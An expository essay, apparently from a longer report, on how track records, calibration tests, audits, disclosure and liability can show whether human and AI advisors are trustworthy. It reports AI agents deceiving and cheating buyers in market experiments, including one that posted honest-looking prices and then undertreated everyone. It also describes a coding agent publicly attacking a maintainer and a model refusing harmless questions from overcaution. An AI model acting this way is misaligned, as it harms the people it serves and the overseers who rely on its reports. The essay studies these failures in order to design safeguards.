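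When identities are easy to create, feedback is also easy to fake. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe Cairn, a service they built to let AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. In simulations with honest raters, its scores came within about 0.02 of agents' true accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores stayed reliable while dishonest raters were a minority but failed abruptly as their share approached half. If new identities are free, one operator can create enough dishonest raters to reach that share.

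Cairn gives recent ratings more weight, because online services change quickly. A rating loses half its weight every three days, so after ten days about a tenth of that weight remains. An agent with a bad record can therefore recover by waiting, without changing its name. In the simulations, agents that began well and then turned bad lost most of their work once the system had identified them. Their bad ratings then faded, other agents tried them again, and the system had to identify them again.

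Avoiding every agent with a low score caused a different failure. Nobody used those agents, so the system got no new evidence about them and identified almost none of the liars. Somebody has to keep testing advisors with low scores, preferably on questions where a wrong answer does no harm.

A single score can also make an agent seem to have skills it doesn't. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record for each kind of work, including how strictly the work was checked. In their example, a client needs a security audit. One agent has fixed bugs in 500 programs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Another has done only 30 security audits, but human experts approved 85% of them, and it gets the job. The homeowner could likewise ignore a chatbot's record on recipes. The design is still a proposal, and it leaves open how new agents should earn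 their first ratings and how to stop agents and reviewers from colluding.

Kalu and colleagues want software projects to consider the track record of an agent's operator as well as the agent's own. They describe a coding agent that published a blog post attacking a project's maintainer by name after the project rejected its work. Blocking that agent would achieve little if its operator could send another. But even a record tied to a known person protects clients only while that person controls the account. In 2018, attackers stole the login of a trusted maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking code, and released malicious updates under the maintainer's name.

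## Published track records and how people use them

A track record compares a home inspector's past advice with what happened afterwards, so a homeowner can see how often he was right. Customer ratings show whether other people liked him. Governments and regulators have published track records for surgeons and financial advisers, with mixed results, and companies now publish test scores for AI models.

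### How many cases a record needs

Suppose one inspector is right about 70% of roofs and another about 65%. Luck can easily hide a gap that small. Statisticians commonly want a comparison that would report a false difference only 5% of the time if the inspectors were equally good, and would detect the real difference 80% of the time. Each inspector then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

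cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For 70% and 65%, that is about 1,370 roofs each. An inspector who sees 200 roofs a year, and learns how every one of them fared, needs almost seven years.

Distinguishing an inspector who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes about 350 roofs each, and distinguishing 70% from 50% takes about 90 each. A short record can therefore be enough to identify a very bad advisor, but not to rank two decent ones. The comparison takes fewer roofs if both inspectors assess the same ones. For example, if only the better inspector is right on 10% of the roofs and only the other is right on 5%, about 470 roofs are enough to detect that five-point difference in accuracy.

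Someone who picks the best record out of many is also likely to be picking partly for luck. Imagine 100 inspectors who are all right 65% of the time and have each seen 50 roofs. The luckiest will probably have a record of about 82%, and on the next 50 roofs he will most likely fall back to about 65%. The superforecasters described earlier did not fall back like this, although working with new teammates may have masked some decline.

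These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose a forecaster answers 50 questions about AI companies' revenue and test scores, all of which depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If she underestimates that speed, she will get most of the questions wrong, and her 50 answers may be little better evidence of her skill than a single answer would be.

### How an ignorant forecaster can look calibrated

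For advisors who give probabilities, a common check is calibration, which a forecaster can pass without being useful, as noted earlier. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and two forecasters give these chances of rain:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | | |
| Forecaster A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
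| Forecaster B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but B at least had to notice that it rains half the time. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost sure of ending up calibrated, whatever the weather does, provided he randomises his forecasts. Their paper, *Asymptotic Calibration*, shows that randomising is necessary, because any other forecaster would be uncalibrated under some pattern of weather. If it rained whenever his forecast was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast would miss by at least 50 points.

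*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature, in which the forecaster's loss is his calibration error. If he knows how nature chooses the weather, including any randomness in the choice, he can work out the true chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest permitted figure. His error will be tiny, so he has a good reply to every strategy nature might use. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, guarantees that a single randomised strategy does about as well against all of them. He can use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather.

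Stricter calibration tests don't solve the problem. For example, an examiner might check odd and even days separately, or only days that follow two dry days. Vohra, Alvaro Sandroni and Rann Smorodinsky proved that an ignorant forecaster can eventually satisfy every check on a list fixed in advance, even an infinite list that includes every check a computer could carry out.

Sandroni then extended the result beyond calibration. If a test produces a result after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it at least 95% of the time, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it at least 95% of the time, however the weather turns out. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because he can treat the test as a random draw from the possible tests, which is itself a test. A proper scoring rule doesn't help either if he is the only forecaster,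 because the examiner can't tell whether a poor score is due to his ignorance or to weather that is hard to predict.

These theorems don't mean that ignorant forecasters are common or that the tests are easy to pass. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a problem as hard as factoring large numbers. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test. This warning applies more to a language model with billions of parameters than to a roof inspector.

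### Comparing rivals on the same questions

The impossibility result does not hold when the examiner compares forecasters and one of them knows the true probabilities. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that a simple test can then identify which of two experts is informed, with any desired reliability, within a fixed time.

The test measures which forecaster gave the actual weather a higher probability. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day and the other gives 50%. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the true chance of rain is 80%, the odds typically reach 100 to 1 after about 24 days.

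*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when a rival made a particular forecast. In the table above, it rains every time A says 100%, while B says 50% on those days. B is calibrated when judged alone but fails this check. A true expert always passes it, whatever the others do, and false experts fail except in a small set of cases.

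Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all fool a test designed to pick out one who does, without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart offer a variant that several false experts cannot all pass, but it also rejects some true experts. The practical lesson is to publish AI advisors' answers beside those of rivals on the same questions, as the forecasting benchmarks described earlier do.

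A principal with only one candidate might learn something from whether that candidate accepts a bet. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) treats an expert as someone who knows how to find the answer rather than someone who already has it. To adapt one of its examples, suppose rotten roofs leak 75% of the time and sound ones 25%, and an expert with a moisture meter can correctly tell which kind a roof is three times in four. The homeowner offers $450 to anyone who will name the less likely outcome, leak or no leak, and pay her $1,000 if it happens.

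A charlatan who thinks the roof equally likely to be rotten or sound expects to lose $50. An expert with the same opinion uses the meter, which cuts the chance of paying the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and expects to gain $75 before paying for the reading. But a charlatan who is wrongly sure that the roof is sound will accept the contract, because he expects to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan. Their contract also requires someone who can pay the $1,000 penalty, which for a chatbot means its provider.

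### What report cards did to surgery

Published records can also change which cases an advisor accepts. A surgeon who operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die, has an overall death rate of 3.6%. The surgeon can cut that rate to 2% without becoming more skilful by turning the sicker patients away.

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see things about their patients that the data leave out. In a survey from the period, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

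*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) measured the effect by comparing the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states, using Medicare data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had found large improvements in New York, but most of them looked only at people who had the operation, and surgeons could choose whom to operate on. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals have little say over who arrives in an emergency.

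After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4 to 5% less ill than expected from the trend elsewhere, judging by their hospital use in the previous year, but heart attack patients showed no such difference. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to a bypass, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, since deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in only one of two versions of the analysis.

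The report cards helped in some ways: more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which probably offered better care, and healthier patients had slightly better outcomes. But costs rose, and Dranove and colleagues conclude that the cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. They did not study later years, when hospitals would have had more time to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post on this research, cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that also found that public report cards led to both patient selection and better quality. Keeping the cards private seems to remove both effects.

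A chatbot's record can be manipulated in the same way if it covers only the questions the chatbot chose to answer. A developer could raise its recorded accuracy by training it to send owners of difficult roofs to a professional. Testers can prevent this by asking every model about the same fixed set of roofs and reporting how many it declined, whereas surgeons can't all be tested on the same patients.

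### When a public record goes unread

BrokerCheck, a public website run by the US financial industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists each adviser's jobs, customer disputes and disciplinary history. An adviser can't escape this record by taking a new name, as an online agent can.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck records to follow all 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted only the more serious kinds of entry, such as regulatory offences and disputes settled in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had at least one. The median payment to a customer was $40,000.

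Advisers with misconduct on their records were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm in the same county and year. Clients could have avoided much of the harm by checking their adviser's record.

Employers responded to misconduct, and about half of the advisers who committed it had left their jobs by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more people with similar records. These firms paid less and were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence.

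Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, attribute the firms' survival largely to clients who don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households than at those serving wealthy or professional investors, and 19% more common in counties with below-average incomes and education. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since such clients might be easier to cheat for other reasons.

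People who did act on the records applied them unevenly. Women were nine percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct, even though their offences, if anything, cost firms less on average. The gap disappeared at firms with equal numbers of male and female executives.

Since the research first circulated, several regulators have prioritized inspecting firms that hire repeat offenders. That may do more good than expecting each client to search a database. Most chatbot users will never read test results either, so a published record will probably help them mainly through people who do read it, such as regulators, insurers and companies choosing which model to offer their customers.

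### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Some disclosures concern an advisor's motives instead of past results. If the inspector tells the homeowner that roofers pay him a commission, she can in principle subtract the bias from his estimate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people do this. One participant guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for an accurate guess. Another, who had a better look at the jar, gave advice. Some advisors earned more if the guess was too high, and only some of the people they advised knew this.

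Disclosure made the advice more biased, and people did not discount it enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may feel a warning entitles them to exaggerate, and that they may also exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect from the listener. If the inspector adds $1,000 to his estimate when he keeps the commission secret and $2,500 when he discloses it, the homeowner has to subtract an extra $1,500 to be no worse off.

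Later work makes it less certain that disclosure harms the person advised. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, covers a 2011 follow-up by the same team and a successful replication by Sunita Sah in 2019. In both studies, there was little or no sign that disclosure made people's own estimates higher or less accurate. It also didn't lead them to discount the advice more. The evidence that disclosure fails to protect people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurts them. According to Sah's 2023 review, *The paradox of disclosure*, people who learn of a conflict of interest also trust the advisor less but can feel more pressure to comply, perhaps because refusing would look like an accusation.

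Disclosure works better when advisors can avoid the conflict. In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisors who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided it so that they could report having none. A travel company can likewise decide whether to take an airline's money before it sets up its booking assistant. A rule requiring it to name its sponsors might lead it to refuse the money. If it takes the money anyway, disclosure alone is unlikely to protect the traveller.

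### Records for AI advisors

An AI model can build a long track record much faster than a person can. In an afternoon, a developer can test two unreleased models on photographs of the same 1,370 roofs with known histories, and it can repeat the test as often as it likes. The record also applies to every copy of the model, so a homeowner in one town can rely on tests run in another.

But the developer usually runs the tests, and the scores can mislead. For example, test questions may have leaked into the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to one in seven test questions and gets 65% of new questions right, it will score 70%. Those extra five points are enough to hide the difference that took 1,370 cases to detect.

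Selective reporting can make a track record look better than it should. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 65%. The best of them will score about 69% by luck, and the developer can release that version with its score. It could also run 20 different tests and publish only the best results. To detect this, outsiders would have to know about every test the developer ran, and they seldom do.

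A test may also differ from the way people ask for advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some of them with the help of a language model. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Those models are now old, but much of the failure lay in the exchange between person and model, and a better test score does not necessarily mean that this exchange has improved.

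The advisor with the higher score may not be the more useful one. Suppose an inspector sees equal numbers of sloping and flat roofs, and is right about 80% of the sloping ones and 60% of the flat ones. One model is right about 75% of both kinds. Another is right about 60% of sloping roofs and 80% of flat ones, so its overall accuracy is only 70%. If the inspector relies on his own judgment or the model's, whichever is better for each kind of roof, he is right 77.5% of the time with the first model and 80% with the second. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) makes this point generally and adds that disagreement takes up an expert's time. It proposes advisors that learn one expert's weaknesses and give advice only when it is worth the interruption. The paper tests the idea mainly in simulations.

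Model updates can make an AI advisor's track record outdated, a problem that human records mostly lack. A roof inspector changes slowly, so his record over the last five years helps predict how well he will do next year, but a provider may replace a model within months. If a chatbot assesses roofs in October and the results arrive in April, the record may describe a model that nobody can use any more. The provider could test the new model on the October photographs, but that model may have learned from text written after the winter, including reports of which roofs leaked. Testers who guard against this more carefully have to wait longer for fresh results.

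### Independent audits

Outside auditors could deal with some of these faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. Most outside assessments now rely on public information. Developers that grant deeper access can still influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

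The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. The second gives auditors more access and covers the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. The highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

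Each audit finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed, for example after a major update. Brundage and colleagues note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want automated monitoring between full audits. Under a similar rule for advice, a provider would take a chatbot's accuracy score off its website when it replaced the model.

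Auditors have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company they audit pays them. The proposal would make them disclose financial ties, but the experiments with coin jars suggest that disclosure alone is a weak safeguard. Its stronger measures are limits on shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

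These audits would cover cyberattacks, the theft of models, and dangerous errors such as false medical information. The homeowner could not use them to find out which chatbot is better at judging roofs. But auditors with access to a company's internal test results could also check whether it had published all of them, which would make its accuracy figures more credible.

### Whether people reward a good record

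A record helps the homeowner only if she gives more weight to advisors with better records. Psychologists measure how much weight people give advice in "judge-advisor" experiments, in which a participant makes an estimate, hears an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. If a participant first guesses that a repair will cost $4,000, hears $10,000 and settles on $6,000, the advice has a weight of one third because she moved a third of the way toward it.

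People typically give advice less weight than their own opinion, often around a third. They lose little accuracy by doing this when the advisor is no better than they are. If both make independent errors of the same typical size, a weight of one half cuts the average squared error by 50%, and a weight of one third cuts it by 44%. But if a home inspector's errors are typically half as large as the homeowner's, she should give his advice a weight of 80%, which would cut her average squared error by 80%. A weight of one third would cut it by only 53%.

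In experiments published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that participants responded to advisors' past accuracy. Participants formed opinions of an advisor quickly, but an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

People seem to judge machines especially harshly for their mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Experienced forecasters did not, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

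The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of machines and lose trust when they see them fail. An honest record would then reduce trust by showing people the errors. A chatbot with a published error rate of 30% might lose users to one that is wrong more often but has no published record. Showing the inspectors' error rates beside the chatbot's should help, though Dietvorst's participants had seen such a comparison and many still chose the human.

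Some claims that people misuse AI advice rest on thin evidence. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that reported flawed human decisions with AI help. Only 10 gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the right choice. Someone who doesn't know how often an AI is right, or how bad a mistake would be, can't know how far to trust it. A good track record would show how often the AI is right.

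Blanchard and colleagues reviewed evidence on what happens when an organisation's AI advisor, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant, gives plausible but false answers. Experiments in such settings are rare, so most of their evidence comes from related tasks like AI-assisted search and quizzes. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which studies often conflate. In one experiment on choosing a car, people found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

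General warnings had little effect on how much people relied on AI advice. Medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't see it. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones, probably because links make checking easier.

In one study covering three kinds of task, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. A track record broken down by type of question could provide such descriptions. If a chatbot's record shows that it often misses rot under flat roofs, the owner of a flat roof knows to get a second opinion, which she could not learn from an overall accuracy of 70%. The provider would have to retest the chatbot after every update, because the new model may fail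 on different roofs.

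## Liability as an incentive: models and market experiments

A homeowner who never looked up her inspector's record can still sue him when the roof leaks. If she wins, he has to pay for the damage, and that prospect gives him a reason to inspect the house carefully.

### How expected damages encourage care

Suppose rot that the inspector misses will cost the homeowner $10,000. With a quick look, the inspector has a 10% chance of missing it. A thorough inspection takes $300 more of his time and cuts the chance to 2%. It prevents $800 of expected damage for $300, so he ought to do it.

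Under strict liability, the inspector pays for any rot he misses, however careful he was. A quick look then costs him $1,000 in expected damages, while a thorough inspection costs $300 in time and $200 in expected damages. Under negligence, he pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept a thorough inspection as reasonable, it costs him only the $300 in time. Under either rule, a thorough inspection costs him less than a quick look.

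The homeowner bears the remaining $200 of risk under negligence, but not under strict liability. Negligence also requires a court to decide what a reasonable inspector would have done and what this one did. For a chatbot, the court would have to judge whether the provider chose its training data well and tested the model enough, and the provider holds most of the evidence. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the provider, which knows its own costs.

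But strict liability still needs a definition of bad advice, or the inspector would also pay for leaks that were only bad luck.

### When the threat is too weak

The inspector's incentive shrinks if the homeowner may be unable to prove her case, or if he has too little money to pay. The table shows his expected costs in each situation.

| Situation | Strict liability, quick look | Strict liability, thorough | Negligence, quick look | Negligence, thorough |
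|---|---|---|---|---|
| He always pays in full | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $300 |
| She can prove one case in four | $250 | $350 | $250 | $300 |
| He has only $3,500 | $350 | $370 | $350 | $300 |

If the client can prove only one case in four, a quick look is cheaper for the inspector under both rules. Cases about advice are often hard to prove, because the client has to show that the advice was wrong, that she followed it, and that better advice would have saved the roof. Courts could restore the incentive to inspect carefully by awarding four times the damage, or $40,000, but few inspectors could pay that much.

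With a chatbot, much of the evidence may be in logs that the company controls. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence about how a person and an AI reached a decision is truly unavailable. It adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. If companies could win cases by keeping poor records, they would have a reason to do so.

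An inspector with only $3,500 loses the same amount whether the damage is $3,500 or $10,000. Strict liability no longer makes him careful, but a negligence rule does, because he owes nothing if he inspects thoroughly. A small company selling roof advice from somebody else's AI model may also have too little money to cover the damage, while the model's developer can usually pay. Insurance can cover what the company can't, as the next section explains.

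### Caution that harms clients

Liability can also make advisors too careful. When doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, it is called defensive medicine. In 1996, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported that after US states limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that spending on hospital care was about 5% lower for US military patients who had no right to sue, and they could not detect any harm to those patients. Much of the care that doctors add because of liability therefore seems to do little for patients.

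A chatbot's provider can protect itself more cheaply by having the chatbot refuse to answer. Suppose an answer about a roof saves the homeowner $200 on average but has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage. The answer is worth $150 to her, net of the risk. If the provider earns two cents from the answer and is strictly liable, it faces $50 in expected damages, so it does better by refusing. A human inspector could recover the $50 by raising his fee, which the provider of a free chatbot can't do. A negligence rule gives the provider less reason to refuse, as long as it can tell in advance what a court will accept as reasonable care.

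Hedging takes even less effort. If a chatbot ends every answer by telling the user to consult a roofer, the warning may help its provider in court, but it is useless to a homeowner trying to judge whether her roof is in danger.

Training can easily make a model overcautious. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 on 250 harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. One, for example, was how to kill a computer process. The model refused more than a third of the questions. Llama 2 is now old, and nothing suggests that fear of lawsuits caused the refusals, but a provider facing large damages would have less reason to correct them.

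### A market where buyers can't judge what they need

Economists have tested liability in markets for credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. A homeowner whose roof stops leaking after a $15,000 replacement does not learn whether a $500 patch would have worked. The roofer can cheat her by doing too little, doing more than she needs, or charging for work he didn't do.

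The standard experiment turns this into a game. A buyer is equally likely to have a large or a small problem and doesn't know which she has. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem. The cheap one costs him 2 and solves only a small problem. The buyer gets 10 if her problem is solved and nothing otherwise. The seller posts a whole-number price for each treatment. If the buyer accepts, the seller learns what she needs, treats her and charges her. If she stays out of the market, she gets 1.6.

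With no rules, a seller who cares only about money always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two prices, p. The buyer can work this out. Her problem is small half the time, so she expects

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p

The buyer accepts only if her expected payoff is at least 1.6, so the price p can be at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. The seller then earns a profit of 1, the buyer expects 2, and every large problem goes unsolved. Their combined gain is 3, whereas proper treatment would have produced 6 (10 minus an average cost of 4).

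Two rules could fix this. Liability, in these experiments, means the seller must solve the problem. The buyer is then certain to gain 10 − p, where p is the price. Competition should push the price down to 5, which leaves the seller 1 after his average cost of 4. Verifiability means the buyer can see which treatment she received and pays the price for that one. If a seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, he earns 1 from either and has no reason to cheat. In theory, either rule achieves the full gain of 6.

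### What human sellers did

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions on 936 students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers who played 16 rounds. Some groups had liability, verifiability or both. In some, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, which allowed sellers to build a reputation, and in some, buyers could choose among the four sellers. Sellers who attracted no buyer also got 1.6. In groups without competition or rules, a seller could earn at most 1 from a trade, so theory predicts no trade.

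The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved, over what everyone would have earned by staying out.

| Rule | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

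Liability made by far the largest difference. In the simplest market, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 82%. Even with liability, 65% of the sellers who could overcharge did so, but buyers seemed to care most about getting the problem solved.

Verifiability failed because sellers rarely set prices that earned them the same profit from both treatments, which would have made them trustworthy. In the simplest market, only 4% of offers did this, while 94% made the cheap treatment more profitable. Sellers then left 60% of large problems unsolved. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that asking a mechanic to put the replaced parts in the boot of the car is not a remedy.

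Reputation increased trade from 45% to 63% when there were no other rules. But sellers undertreated buyers about as often as before, and only the sellers earned more. Buyers knew only their own history with each seller, and a buyer whose problem went away could not tell whether she had needed the expensive treatment. Public records might work better than these private histories. Competition lowered prices by about two units, which helped buyers under liability but didn't stop undertreatment without it.

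People also behaved better than the theory predicted. With no rules, 13 of 48 sellers gave the right treatment every time. Buyers trusted sellers somewhat more than this justified, and earned 1.0 on average when they could have had 1.6 by staying out.

### What happened when AI models took over

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the competitive version of this game with AI models, people and mixtures of the two. Everyone played each market once, and sellers without customers earned nothing. The AI in every role was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei also tried an earlier Claude Opus, GPT-4o and several Llama models, but these models had trouble following the game.

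Erlei simulated markets made up entirely of AI models, with 40 markets for each combination of seller objective and rule. Sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, be fair to the buyer, or maximise the total for both, or they were given no objective. Whatever the sellers' objective, every buyer approached a seller when there was liability, and none did when there wasn't.

The buyers' distrust was mostly justified. Sellers with a selfish objective, or with none, cheated whenever they could, and their prices were too high to attract a cautious buyer. With no rules, sellers told to be fair or to maximise the total mostly chose the right treatment, but they got no customers either because buyers couldn't see their instructions. Under liability, sellers told to maximise the total overcharged 92% of the time, because moving money from buyer to seller leaves the total unchanged. Sellers told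 to be fair charged the honest price 98% of the time.

Erlei then had people buy from selfish AI sellers and compared the results with a market in which people played both roles. One version of the AI had only the game's instructions, while the others had also read 300 results from either AI or human markets. Efficiency is total income as a share of the highest possible total. Income includes the 1.6 that buyers get for staying out, so a market in which no one buys scores 27%.

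| Rule | Buyers who approached a human | Buyers who approached an AI | Efficiency, human sellers | Efficiency, AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44–50% | 61% | 37–38% |
| Verifiability | 66% | 67% with human data, lower otherwise | 65% | 39–43% |
| Liability | 78% | 77–78% | 84% | 83–84% |

Liability removed the difference in both trust and efficiency. Without it, buyers who dealt with AI sellers did badly. With no rules, four buyers in the AI markets earned a total of 3.6 when the AI had only its instructions, and slightly less than zero when it had also read earlier results. They would have earned 6.4 if they had all stayed out.

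The AI that had read human results also showed that prices alone can't guarantee honesty. Under verifiability, it charged 4 and 8, so it made the same profit on either treatment. Human buyers took this as a sign of good faith and approached it as often as they approached people. It then gave everyone the cheap treatment, although cheating earned it nothing extra.

Liability also did not determine how sellers and buyers split the gains from trade. Under liability, human sellers took about a third of the market's income, while two of the three AI versions charged 8 and took about 62%. The third had learned from AI markets to charge 6, which left most of the gain to buyers. A seller therefore has a reason to use an AI even where the law protects buyers from bad treatment.

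### Letting buyers see the AI's objective

In the last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. Each seller played some markets where only a selfish AI was available and others where they could choose the AI's objective, and sellers delegated even more often when they could choose. Selfishness and maximising the total were the most popular objectives, and about 20% chose fairness. Buyers always knew whether a seller had delegated, but only some of them could see the AI's objective. The table gives the results with no other rules.

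| The AI's objective | Efficiency | Income per buyer | Income per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller, visible | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller, hidden | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, visible | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish, hidden | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When sellers chose the objective and buyers could see it, the share of buyers picking a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share picking one that maximised the total rose from 20% to 58%. Disclosure worked here because buyers could switch to a better AI. When every AI was selfish, disclosure mainly led buyers to choose human sellers or leave the market.

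Erlei estimates that disclosure raised efficiency by roughly 20 percentage points and liability raised it by about 35. Disclosure made no significant difference when liability was already in place. Disclosure therefore looks most useful where liability is hard to enforce, as it often is for advice.

But sellers earned the most, 1.9 each, with a selfish AI whose objective was hidden, so they would not all disclose it voluntarily. A claim that an AI puts the customer first is also unreliable unless somebody checks it. In the experiment, the disclosed instruction was always the real one, but a travel company could publish a friendly instruction for its booking assistant and run another. The rule would therefore need an auditor who can see the instruction the company actually uses.

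One-shot play leaves out repeat customers and public ratings, which might restrain a selfish AI or let a clever one build trust before exploiting it. The experiments used a single model that is now two years old, and changing the wording of its instructions could change its prices. Both the human and the AI studies assumed that sellers always diagnose correctly and that liability always works. In practice, liability usually means damages after a lawsuit, with the problems of proof and payment described above. Real chatbots also make honest mistakes, which a rule against cheating does not address.

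### Should the developer or the user pay?

When a professional relies on an AI that makes a mistake, either the professional or the developer could be made to pay for the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the legal economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, any of them who faces no liability will do too little. With AI advice, the developer can make the system more accurate and the professional can check its answers.

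*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might harm a patient. An AI recommends one of them, but when it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check for a hallucination, but the check doesn't always find one.

The paper's illustrative figures, restated in dollars, show the conflict. A risky procedure is worth $4,000 to the doctor but has a 30% chance of causing the patient $20,000 of harm, which would also cost the doctor $4,000 in reputation. Checking costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Suppose the AI is reliable half the time.

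| | Doctor doesn't check | Doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harming the patient | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Doctor's expected gain if the doctor is liable | $600 | $1,120 |
| Doctor's expected gain if the developer is liable | $2,100 | $1,420 |

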